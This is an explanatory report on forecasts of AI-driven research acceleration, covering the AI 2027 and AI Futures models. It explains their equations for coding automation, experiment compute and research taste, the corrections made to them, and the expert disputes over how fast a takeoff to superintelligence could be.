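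Davidson and Houlden's median *r* of 1.2, from Forethought's model, gives a ratio of 0.89. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute most of the difference to how to measure improvements in software. Davidson mainly looked at how much less compute new algorithms need to match old results. Kokotajlo and Lifland also wanted to count how much more compute old algorithms would need to match new results, which may be more than anyone could supply. Their example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years without playing as well as the best chess programs. Davidson had doubled his estimate to allow for this, but they thought that was too little.

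They may be right, but their higher *r* comes from guesses about milestones, and nobody has measured the effect they describe. They also reported Erdil and Barnett's opposing argument that *r* is probably near or below 1 because research needs experiments and data, which would limit the gain in software efficiency to less than tenfold.

### Speeding up the arrival of the Superhuman Coder

Lifland and Jurkovic used the same kind of calculation to move the forecast date of the SC itself earlier. In their timelines model, they first estimated how many months away the SC would be at the 2024 pace of progress, using either the time-horizon curve or a list of missing skills. They then assumed that AI would speed up software research, from about 1.1x at the start to 8.5x at the SC in Lifland's version and 5.5x in Jurkovic's. They treated software as half of AI progress and computing power, which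 AI didn't speed up, as the other half, so an 8.5x speed-up in software made overall progress 4.75 times as fast.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) explains a mistake in how the code raised the speed-up between those two values. Halfway to the SC, the code used the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06x. Lifland had meant to interpolate the speed-up minus 1. The geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5 is 0.87, so the speed-up at that point should have been 1.87x.

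Suppose the SC is 60 months away at the 2024 pace. Lifland's values shorten that to 31 months with the mistake and 39 without it. In the full model, correcting the mistake moved the median by nine months. The same mistake would hardly affect the takeoff forecast, because speed-ups there start at 5x and subtracting 1 makes little difference. The step from SC to SAR takes a little under five months either way.

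The project credits titotal, the physicist who criticised the time-horizon curve, with finding the problem. titotal ran the calculation backwards and got a speed-up of about 0.6x for 2022, which would mean AI had been slowing research down. Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made software progress 3% to 30% faster from 2022 to 2024. The corrected speed-up can't fall below 1, and it roughly matches six people's estimates of how much earlier AI models had helped. The forecasting model is therefore consistent with its makers' beliefs about the past, which are also guesses.

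The original timelines model also did not account for diminishing returns before the SC. In the model, if AI made research twice as fast and stayed at that level, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. Companies have kept software improving steadily by adding more and more research effort. But if ideas get harder to find, doubling that effort once raises the growth rate only temporarily and leaves companies ahead by a fixed amount.

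Lifland changed this in May 2025 so that each doubling of total research effort gave the same amount of progress. He credited Peter Johnson, an outside critic, with suggesting or inspiring this and the other changes he made that month. The AI Futures Project later said it hadn't realised it was making the original assumption. It had offered to pay for criticism of the model, and it paid Johnson and titotal $500 each.

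### Bottlenecks and experiment compute

A common objection to speed-ups as large as 250x is that the slowest part of a process limits the whole (Amdahl's law). If researchers spend 10% of their time on something AI can't speed up, research can't go more than 10 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that AI can also change which work gets done. If it chooses experiments that are twice as informative, progress doubles even though each experiment takes just as long.

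One participant in *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, an online discussion of the same objection, pointed out that the milestones already account for bottlenecks. An AI isn't a SAR until it is better than every human researcher at every part of the job, including the part that is hardest for AI. A stubborn bottleneck would therefore delay the milestone, adding to the human-only years rather than reducing the speed-up. This answers the objection for thinking and coding, but a SAR still has to wait for its experiments to finish.

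The takeoff forecast accounted for that wait only through the forecasters' guesses about speed-ups, such as the 22% for researchers with a thirtieth of the compute. Experiment compute wasn't a separate input, so a company that doubled its chips would get the same forecast as one that didn't, unless someone changed the speed-ups by hand. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed growth in training and experiment compute among the things they hadn't had time to model. Leaving out that growth makes takeoff look slower if chips become more plentiful, but it also makes it easier to overlook how much a 250x speed-up depends on finding experiments that need very little compute.

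Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. They had split the work of estimating the inputs between them, and had described the result as closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's.

### How far the forecasters disagreed

FutureSearch's forecasters made their own estimates for AI 2027, and most were slower. Their median time from SC to SAR was 0.55 years, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3. For the step from SAR to SIAR, they thought humans would need less time, 11.5 years instead of 19, but that the step would take one calendar year instead of 0.3. They expected AI to help less with this step. Dividing their median human time by their median calendar time suggests an average speed-up of about 12x, compared with about 64x in Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculation.

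FutureSearch also expected the SC itself later. After adjustments for factors outside the models, Jurkovic's median was 2028, Lifland's was 2030 and FutureSearch's was 2033, with an 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050. Much of the difference came from how long each thought AI would take to learn the missing skills. FutureSearch thought AI would need 18 months at the 2024 pace to learn to work from vague descriptions without ready-made tests, while Lifland estimated 6 months and Jurkovic 3. For handling very large codebases, FutureSearch estimated 11 months and the other two estimated 3 each.

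None of these medians was as early as March 2027, the takeoff forecast's starting date, although 2027 was among the most likely single years in every version of the model. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for artificial general intelligence, which the group equates with TED-AI. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland moved his to 2033 that July, partly because of the corrections to the timelines model, and by August Kokotajlo's was the end of 2029.

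## From automated coding to faster research

For AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated directly that a Superhuman Coder would make software research five times as fast. The AI Futures Model instead calculates the speed-up with a chain of equations linking the share of coding AI can do to the growth of software efficiency. Thomas Kwa of METR summarised the chain in a comment under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum version of the AI Futures Project's December post. Most of the steps weaken the effect of automated coding, and a company that gets a hundred times as much coding done may run only about three times as many experiments.

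### The automation curve

The model treats coding as a long list of tasks, some of which need a much more capable AI than others. The share that AI can do follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again:

*f* = 1.05 / (1 + e^(−*kx*)).

Here *x* is the number of tenfold increases in effective compute since the middle of the curve (negative before that point), and *k* sets how steep the curve is.

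The 1.05 sets the curve's ceiling at 105%, although the share of tasks AI can do stops at 100%. The extra 5% makes the curve cross 100% at a definite level of effective compute, which is the level of an Automated Coder (AC).

Kwa, in his research note for METR, calls the 105% ceiling "somewhat arbitrary", and the choice can matter a lot. If *k* is 1, going from 90% to 100% of tasks takes a 16-fold increase in effective compute with a ceiling of 105%, a 6-fold increase with 110%, and about a 320-fold increase with 101%. The ceiling can change the AC's date only when the anchor is coding uplift, because the other two anchors fix the point where the curve reaches 100%.

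Kwa also uses a logistic curve in his own simpler model, but with a ceiling of 100%. He reasons that once AI does most of the work, each further gain in capability should automate a constant fraction of what remains. The AI Futures Model automates the last tasks faster than that because its curve has a ceiling of 105%. This is an optimistic assumption about the part of the curve with the least evidence.

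### Adding up human and AI labour

AI keeps getting better at a task after it first becomes able to do it. The model therefore gives AI an efficiency at each task, which is zero until AI can do the task and then rises as a power of effective compute. The labour on task *i* is

*G*ᵢ = *H*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ × *A*ᵢ,

where *H* is human labour, *A* is the compute running AI coders on that task and *e* is AI's efficiency at it. The model sends engineers and AI coders to the tasks where they add the most. The company's total coding labour is then

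*L* = (average of *G*ᵢ⁻²)^(−1/2).

Raising a small number to the power of −2 gives a large one, so the tasks with the least labour dominate the average. Suppose every task starts with 1 unit of labour, and AI supplies 100 units on half of them. If the engineers stay on their original tasks, total coding labour rises by only 41%, because the other half of the tasks still have 1 unit each. If all the engineers move to those tasks, each task there has 2 units, and total coding labour rises to 2.8 times its starting level.

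With no substitution between tasks, as in Kwa's model, the second figure would be 2. The exponent of −2 allows a little substitution, so plenty of labour on one task partly makes up for a shortage on another. For example, a company with unlimited AI-written tests might need less careful work from its engineers elsewhere. This has a large effect as the AC approaches. When AI can do 90% of tasks in unlimited quantities, coding labour rises 32-fold with the model's exponent and 10-fold without substitution.

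The model's makers, replying to Kwa, described this way of combining tasks as standard in economics but "not necessarily good". They would have preferred to represent how engineers delegate work to AI and review the results, but they didn't have a complete version in time. The equations therefore don't separately represent human review, which Armin Ronacher considers the main bottleneck. Review can slow the company down only as one more task that AI can't yet do.

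### Why a hundred coders aren't a hundred times as fast

A company with 100 times as many coders won't finish each piece of software in a hundredth of the time. People duplicate each other's work and wait for each other, and some steps have to come after others. The model allows for this by converting total (parallel) coding labour into serial labour, which measures how much faster the original coders would have to work to achieve the same result:

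*Q* = *L*^0.5.

Four times the coding labour is worth doubling everyone's speed, and 100 times is worth a tenfold increase in speed.

The model uses the same exponent for people and AI. Kwa suggested that very capable AI might coordinate better than human teams, which would reduce the penalty, and one of the model's makers agreed that people and AI would ideally have different penalties. An AI that finishes each task ten times as fast also differs from ten extra engineers because it shortens the steps that have to happen in order.

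Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues for a stricter limit. It gives the example of a company trying to improve a robot factory. The researchers have to find, build and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds, and hiring more researchers can't remove the time those rounds take. An accurate simulator of the production line could, because it would let them run many tests at once. Epoch AI proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and equipment or the technology for dividing up their work.

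Under the square-root rule, a millionfold increase in labour speeds up research a thousandfold. Under Epoch AI's rule, labour beyond the limit adds nothing until the tools improve. The limit makes no difference if the tools improve as quickly as the supply of research labour grows. If they improve more slowly, AI progress might accelerate less sharply, or settle at a higher but steady rate. Software is easier to copy and test in parallel than a factory, so the limit may be higher in AI research, though each generation of AI has to finish training before anyone can build on it.

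### Experiments also need chips

**Experiment throughput** is the rate at which a company gets experiments done, and it depends on both coding and computing power. In the model it is

*X* = [*a* × *K*^(−0.155) + (1 − *a*) × *Q*^(−0.155)]^(−1/0.155).

*Q* is serial coding labour, and *K* is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, because extra chips also have diminishing returns. The weight *a* sets how much compute matters relative to coding. The negative exponent makes the scarcer input count for more, so the two inputs are complements, but only weak ones because the exponent is close to zero.

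Suppose the weights are equal, everything starts at 1, and automation multiplies the company's coding labour by 100. Serial labour is then 10, so its term is 10^(−0.155), or 0.70. Experiment compute hasn't changed, so its term is still 1. The average of the two terms is 0.85, so experiment throughput rises to 0.85^(−1/0.155), or about 2.9 times its starting level.

Another hundredfold increase, to 10,000 times the original labour, raises throughput to only 6.7 times its starting level. More chips would help at that point. With equal weights, multiplying coding labour by 20 doubles throughput, as does multiplying experiment compute by 10. Doing both raises throughput 4.5-fold.

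The 100-fold increase is also larger than the model's median forecast for when the AC arrives, which is a coding uplift of 32x, measured in parallel labour. On the same assumptions, that uplift raises throughput 2.2-fold. A company would need about 1,800 times its original coding labour to reach the fivefold speed-up that AI 2027 gave the Superhuman Coder (SC), unless it also got more chips or better research taste.

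The model gives training, experiments and AI coders fixed shares of the company's chips, which probably makes automated coding look slightly less useful than it would be. A company with more coding than it could use would presumably move some chips from AI coders to experiments. Kwa asked why the model didn't allocate compute optimally. The model's makers replied that they hadn't had time to look into it properly, and that it wasn't obvious what "optimal" should mean. For instance, a company that only wanted the best possible AI at the end of the year would use all its compute for experiments until a certain day, then switch all of it to training.

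### Diminishing returns to software research

Research effort is experiment throughput multiplied by research taste, which grows in its own way and matters most after the AC. If *T* is taste and *S* is software efficiency, then

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1−β) × *T* × *X*.

Dividing both sides by *S* gives a growth rate of *TX*/*S*^β. A higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. If β is 0.5, the growth rate from the same research effort halves each time software efficiency quadruples.

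Suppose software efficiency has been tripling every year, β is 0.5, and the 2.9-fold gain in research effort from automated coding arrives overnight, while everything else keeps growing as before. The company makes 2.1 years' worth of ordinary software progress in the first year, 1.4 in the second, and 1.2 in the third. Eventually it is about two years ahead of where it would have been and progressing at the old rate.

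The final lead is about three years if β is 0.3 and one year if β is 1, the ends of the range in Kwa's model. Automation speeds up AI progress as a whole less than it speeds up software progress. If training compute quadruples every year with or without automation, effective compute grows only 1.8 times as fast as before in the first days after automation, when software is improving 2.9 times as fast.

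Automating coding therefore doesn't necessarily transform research by itself. It can still lead to a transformation if AI's research taste or coding keeps improving, since each improvement raises research effort again. To keep progress accelerating, the company needs more of these improvements or many more chips.

Software gains could also come in bursts. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that AI will probably be better at improving some parts of the training process than others, and that some parts have little room left to improve. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip is already 50% efficient, perfect code would run only twice as fast. An automated coder would be well suited to this work because it can quickly check whether the code runs faster. A company could progress rapidly for a while, then slow down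 once the parts that AI couldn't improve made up most of the remaining cost of training. The AI Futures Model has a single number for software efficiency, so it can't represent such a burst.

The feedback between AI and research also makes past data harder to use. The AI Futures Project needs to know how much effective compute each past doubling of the time horizon required. To simplify the calculation, it used to assume that effective compute was growing as fast as it would have without AI's help. Once AI began to help noticeably, this assumption underestimated growth and therefore the effective compute each doubling required. The model would then have predicted the AC too early, and the project changed the calculation in August 2026.

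### How much would unlimited coding help?

The equal weights in the example were only for illustration. The forecasters set the actual weights partly by estimating how much unlimited, perfect coding labour would multiply the pace of research if a company got no additional chips. Their 90% interval for this maximum multiplier runs from 2 to 201.

In the table, the exponent stays at −0.155 and the weights vary to match different ceilings. The ceiling of 20 is the midpoint of the forecasters' interval on a logarithmic scale. Equal weights give a ceiling of 87.

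| Coding labour | Ceiling of 2 | Ceiling of 20 | Ceiling of 87 | Ceiling of 201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 1.2x | 1.8x | 2.2x | 2.5x |
| 100 times | 1.2x | 2.1x | 2.9x | 3.3x |
| 10,000 times | 1.4x | 3.9x | 6.7x | 8.8x |
| Unlimited | 2x | 20x | 87x | 201x |

The ceilings differ a hundredfold, but the throughput gain from a 32-fold rise in coding labour ranges only from 1.2x to 2.5x. The uncertainty matters much more later in takeoff, when labour is very abundant. Kwa listed this parameter among those that could extend the time from the AC to superintelligence beyond six and a half years, mostly because its uncertainty interval is so wide.

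The exponent is also disputed. Kwa would set it to zero, the Cobb–Douglas case in economics, which has no ceiling. Lifland objected that unlimited compute with a fixed number of researchers would then produce unlimited progress. Kwa doesn't find that so implausible, and adds that the ratio of labour to compute changes too little in the relevant years for the choice to affect his results much. With an exponent of zero, throughput in the worked example would rise 3.2-fold instead of 2.9-fold.

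### The dispute over experiment compute

Forecasts that leave out experiment compute look very different. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the same growth law as the AI Futures Model, but with research labour in place of taste and throughput. They take their numbers from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's study of three areas of AI research. With these numbers, the pace of progress rises tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if nothing else slows it.

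By the average of those estimates, doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast. In the AI Futures Model, with equal weights, doubling the coding labour makes throughput only 1.2 times as high. Part of the difference is that researchers do more than code. But the estimates come from years when companies were adding chips as well as people, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the chips.

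Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) recounts a sceptical argument that writers at Epoch AI based on evidence from manufacturing. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the **elasticity of substitution**, which is 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the exponent in an equation like the one for throughput. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. Below 1, they are complements. The AI Futures Model's ρ of −0.155 gives an elasticity of 0.87. One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. The Epoch AI writers argued that complementarity this strong would stop a software-only takeoff before efficiency had improved tenfold.

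Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought piece, wasn't sure where that figure came from, but calculated that an elasticity of about 0.7 would limit the pace of software progress to roughly 6 times today's. According to Davidson, economists' estimates of the exponent range from about −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, these imply ceilings of about 2 to 100 times today's pace, nearly the same range as the AI Futures Project's interval.

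Davidson doubts that such estimates apply to AI research. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, whereas a takeoff could change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would be getting smarter and faster as well. Estimates over longer periods are closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise production to use whatever has become plentiful. A company with very fast AI researchers might reorganise within weeks.

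These are good reasons not to use the manufacturing figure here, but they don't provide a better estimate. Davidson chose his own range, −0.2 to 0, mainly because he found a ceiling below 30 times rather implausible after thinking through what abundant researchers could do and talking to people in the field. The AI Futures Model's exponent falls inside this range.

#### Estimates from AI companies

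Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by greatly increasing compute per employee, that would suggest compute can substitute for people.

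Their first estimate was an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. For the second, they assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. Such experiments have become more expensive as the largest models have grown, even though each calculation has become cheaper. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

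The answer matters because, with an elasticity below 1 and a fixed supply of chips, explosive growth requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In the AI Futures Model's notation, β would have to be negative. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since progress would then explode even with human researchers alone. (The AI Futures Model can still produce a very fast takeoff with a positive β, because research taste multiplies throughput and isn't subject to its ceiling.)

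The data can't show which calculation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. For the same year, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Getting this ratio wrong by a constant factor wouldn't change the elasticity, but a ratio that rose or fell over the decade would. The assumption is a bigger problem for the second calculation. Because research compute is set at a third of training compute, nearly the same number appears on both sides of the equation, so the very close fit to the data is weaker evidence than it looks.

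The first result is also less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make compute and researchers complements, even though they write that the two were substitutes in all their checks of this result. The lower figure is close to the AI Futures Model's 0.87. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

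#### Whether small experiments are enough

Much of the disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so software progress relieves the shortage. Sceptics answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that better algorithms don't allow more of these because companies use the freed compute to train larger models.

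Forethought replies that the world can run fewer such large experiments than it could ten years ago, because the biggest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. Algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, under which extra researchers could not have made up for the loss at all. It is weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, since companies were also hiring rapidly.

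Researchers can also extrapolate from small experiments to larger ones, and abundant AI labour might make them better at it. But some improvements hardly show up at small scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains with a lot of training compute but relatively small gains with little. A company that tested only small models could miss a similar improvement.

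A company might instead move to research that needs less compute. AI coders could improve the software tools around a model, design more informative experiments, or stop failing experiments early. Davidson argues that only one such route has to work, and that companies will choose whichever makes the best use of plentiful labour. The AI Futures Project leaves this shift out of its model, and Lifland cites the omission as one reason to expect a faster takeoff than the model predicts. The argument is convincing for the early stages, when companies would have a backlog of work they had lacked the engineers to do. It is much less clear how long the backlog would last, and the most valuable ideas in it may still need a large training run to confirm.

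For exponents between −0.2 and 0, the predicted pace of progress is similar until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold, so compute might not slow a software takeoff until late. Even so, Davidson gave only a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

To get better data, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If the elasticity is near zero, they should expect almost no extra progress from doubling the researchers alone. But the survey couldn't distinguish the AI Futures Model from one without any ceiling. With equal weights, doubling coding labour and experiment compute together raises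 throughput about 1.49-fold in both models.

### Where the five-year delay came from

Several of these equations had no counterpart in the AI 2027 timelines model, and adding them changed the forecast substantially. With every input at its median, the time-horizon version of the older model forecast the SC for January 2027, and the AI Futures Model forecast it for December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides this roughly five-year difference into four parts.

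| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly about time horizons | About 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the SC | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's chips and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiment compute included as an input | About 1 year |

About 0.6 years of the first part came from evidence that AI's 80% time horizons had grown more slowly during 2025 than the forecasters' old medians implied. The two years for weaker help from AI arose because the new model includes diminishing returns to software research and gives AI a smaller effect on research in the years before the SC. The project attributes about half of this reduction in AI's effect to correcting the interpolation mistake that titotal found, and the other half to the older model's optimistic way of filling in the years between the present and the SC.

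The five-year difference depends on which version of the older model is used. The January 2027 date assumes that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. With plain exponential growth, the older model's SC date is September 2028, and the difference shrinks to three and a quarter years. The project prefers the larger figure because the new model's median inputs also make each doubling easier than the last.

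The two years attributed to weaker help from AI and the one attributed to experiment compute come from corrections to the model's structure, which would be improvements whatever happened to AI afterwards. The other two years depend on estimates that can go out of date. The time-horizon trend had sped up by April 2026, and in August Halstead noted that nobody had updated the model's projections of chips and staff since December, although he now expected more spending on chips than he had in December.

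## After coding is automated: research taste and the speed of takeoff

In the AI Futures Model, most progress after the Automated Coder (AC) comes from AI's research taste, because a company that already has plenty of code gains little from more. The AI Futures Project divides this period into two stages. The first ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), whose taste matches that of the company's best researcher, and the second ends with superintelligence (ASI).

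How long the first stage takes depends on the company's experiment speed, its AI's research taste and its effective compute when it reaches the AC. In the earlier example, with equal weights and 32 times the coding labour, experiments run about 2.2 times as fast by then. The forecaster enters the AI's research taste at the AC as an input, and the model calculates later taste from how far effective compute rises above its level at the AC.

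In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo checked the starting level of AI research taste against his own expectations. With his inputs, AI would have the taste of a median researcher in May 2030, when automation would be as useful as making every engineer ten times as fast. That seemed about right to him, though he was guessing.

### How AI replaces researchers

The model measures taste by the value a researcher gets from each experiment, with the median researcher at 1. Taste follows a lognormal distribution among people, so each standard deviation above the median multiplies it by the same factor. That factor is about 1.53, because a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has a taste of 3.7.

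AI's research taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations for every tenfold increase in effective compute. AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average across all research positions, including those AI fills.

| AI's research taste | Value (median researcher = 1) | Researchers it replaces | Company's average taste, compared with no AI |
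|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below the median | 0.65 | 16% | 1.02x |
| Median | 1 | 50% | 1.12x |
| 1 above | 1.5 | 84% | 1.5x |
| 2 above | 2.3 | 98% | 2.1x |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.7 | 99.9% | 3.4x |

An AI as good as the median researcher replaces half the staff but raises the company's research taste by only 12%, because the people it replaces contributed the least. The gains become large only once AI is better than most of the researchers.

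Until August 2026, Eli Lifland's median estimate was that AI's research taste would improve by 2.1 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. An AI that started with the median researcher's taste would match the best researcher after about 18 months at that pace, or 9 calendar months if overall AI progress were twice as fast. Kokotajlo's estimate of 3 standard deviations a year shortens those times to 12 and 6 months. If the AI started one standard deviation below the median researcher, Lifland's 18 months would become 23.

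At the end of this stage, a company with 3.4 times its old taste and 2.2 times its old experiment throughput has about 7.5 times its old research effort. AI 2027's 25-fold speed-up was for a more demanding version of the SAR.

Taking the average probably undervalues the best researchers. A top researcher who sets the direction for a whole team contributes more than one person's share, so AI might add little until it can beat that researcher. The modellers considered a different kind of average but ran out of time. They also left out the possibility that a researcher and an AI have better taste together than either alone, which would make AI useful earlier.

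### When better taste is enough to accelerate progress

If a company has automated all its research, gets no more chips and gains nothing from further coding, its experiment throughput is constant. Under the growth law for software research, its software efficiency *S* therefore grows at a rate proportional to *T*/*S*^β, where *T* is research taste and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

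Let *m* be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. With no new chips, effective compute rises only as fast as software efficiency, so taste is proportional to *S*^*m*, and the growth rate is proportional to

*S*^(*m* − β).

If *m* is greater than β, each improvement in software speeds up research by more than it makes the next improvement harder to find, and progress accelerates. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. An online discussion, *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, describes an extreme case in which AI has such good taste that it can infer the next design from old experiments without running new ones.

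The same quantities determine how quickly the doublings follow one another. For taste to double, software efficiency has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/*m*). That changes the growth rate by a factor of 2^(1 − β/*m*), so each doubling of taste takes

2^(β/*m* − 1)

times as long as the one before. This is the formula from the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, with *m*/β in place of *r*. The December 2025 medians were 0.248 for *m* and 0.315 for β, which give 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or about 1.2. In the median case, then, taste alone isn't enough, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last.

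The AI 2027 forecast had a ratio of roughly 0.7. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the two ratios give very different takeoffs.

| Ratio | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 months | 7.2 | 8.6 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 45 months |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 17 months |

Another five doublings would take more than nine years at a ratio of 1.2 and less than three months at 0.7. The ratio can't go below 0.5 in the AI Futures Model, because β/*m* is always positive. But even at 0.5, all the doublings together would take at most twice as long as the first, so this floor doesn't rule out an extremely fast takeoff. A separate limit on how good research taste can get eventually stops the acceleration.

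Progress can continue when the ratio is above 1, because a real company keeps getting chips. If its training compute quadruples every year and *m* is 0.248, its AI's taste becomes 1.4 times as good each year even without software improvements. The newer model therefore gives fewer very fast or very slow takeoffs than the AI 2027 forecast, which left out new chips.

### The December 2025 results

With Lifland's inputs, successive doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. In 17%, the ratio was below 0.7, making them at least as aggressive as the AI 2027 forecast. The chance of going from AC to ASI was 26% in under a year and 43% in under three years.

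Lifland raised the first figure only slightly, to 30%, but the second to 60%, because his main adjustment was for AI's effect on chip-making and the wider economy. Building factories takes longer than changing software, so this effect would do little to speed up a takeoff that was over within months but could greatly shorten one that would otherwise take five years. After these adjustments, Lifland's median for the time from AC to ASI was 2 years, and Kokotajlo's was 1.5.

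Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines. He thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than the values of the inputs, and said he wanted to think more about research steps that have to happen one after another. The model assumes the main obstacle will be a shortage of chips for experiments.

The taste slope matters more than any other input. It is the number of standard deviations that AI's taste gains for a given amount of progress, so it largely determines *m*. The gap between the median and the best researchers also affects *m*, because a wider gap makes each standard deviation worth more. A low starting level of taste lengthens the first stage. Several other inputs can also push the time from AC to ASI past six and a half years within their ranges of uncertainty, including how fast software was improving in 2024, how much a shortage of experiment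 compute slows research, and how far an AI must surpass a SAR before it has expert ability in other fields.

### Measuring research taste

In December 2025 the forecasters had no direct measurements of the taste slope, so they estimated it from how quickly AI had moved from ordinary to outstanding human performance on various other measures. Their evidence for the shape of the human distribution was a survey of 12 people. The answers implied that a standard deviation is worth about as much near the top of the range as over the whole upper half, which supports the lognormal curve.

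A survey about human researchers can't show whether the curve continues beyond them. A Superintelligent AI Researcher is three times as far above the median as the best researcher, so its taste is 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 50 times the median researcher's. Nobody has seen a researcher anywhere near that good, and the value of better ideas could easily level off before that point.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) was the first direct measurement of how fast AI's experimental taste is improving. Jaffe and Sherburn work at P-Zero Research, whose preliminary results Brendan Halstead had cited in August. Their benchmark has eight AI research tasks, which they keep secret. They did publish one task that they left out of the benchmark, in which the goal is to choose the best 500 million tokens (pieces of words) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages.

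The model being tested only describes experiments and interprets the results. The same separate AI always writes the code, so the tested model's coding skill doesn't affect its score. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip. The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task became the baseline. If a model reaches the baseline score in half the chip time, its "compute multiplier" is 2. This is close to the AI Futures Model's idea of taste, in which a company whose taste doubles makes the same progress in half the time on the same chips.

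The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models had doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and every 3 months since.

Jaffe and Sherburn find that research taste has recently doubled with every 4.6-point gain on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, compared with about 8 points in Kokotajlo's August 2026 inputs. When they put their figure into the AI Futures Model, the chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the chance of ASI before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%. The median date for ASI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

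The next table roughly converts these estimates to the same terms. It keeps β and the growth of effective compute at the December 2025 medians, so it shows only the effect of different assumptions about taste.

| Source of the taste estimate | *m* | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 0.29 | 1.07 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
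| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Jaffe and Sherburn, trend before December 2025 | 0.18 | 1.6 |
| Jaffe and Sherburn, trend since December 2025 | 0.63 | 0.7 |

The recent trend gives almost the same ratio as AI 2027, while the older trend gives a slower takeoff than any of the forecasters expected. The forecast speed of takeoff therefore depends heavily on whether progress over the next few years resembles progress over the last year. The 95% interval for the recent trend is 3.1 to 8.8 index points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's 8.

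The AI Futures Project reported that preliminary results from the same research had already led Lifland in August to raise his slope from 2.1 to 2.3 and his ratio of top to median taste from 3.7 to 4. Halstead's figures of 2.69 and 4.35 also drew on the results. Kokotajlo left his slope at 3, which was already higher than the others'. These changes are much smaller than the recent trend would suggest, and there are several reasons for caution.

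The models' final results have improved much more slowly than their compute multipliers. Their scores at the end of the 40 hours, relative to the experts', have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two measures can diverge because scores level off as an attempt goes on. Near the end, an expert may need many extra hours for a slightly better score, so a model that does slightly better can appear to save a lot of computing. The AI Futures Model uses the time saved, so the multiplier is more relevant to it, but a company that cares about the best result it can get may benefit less.

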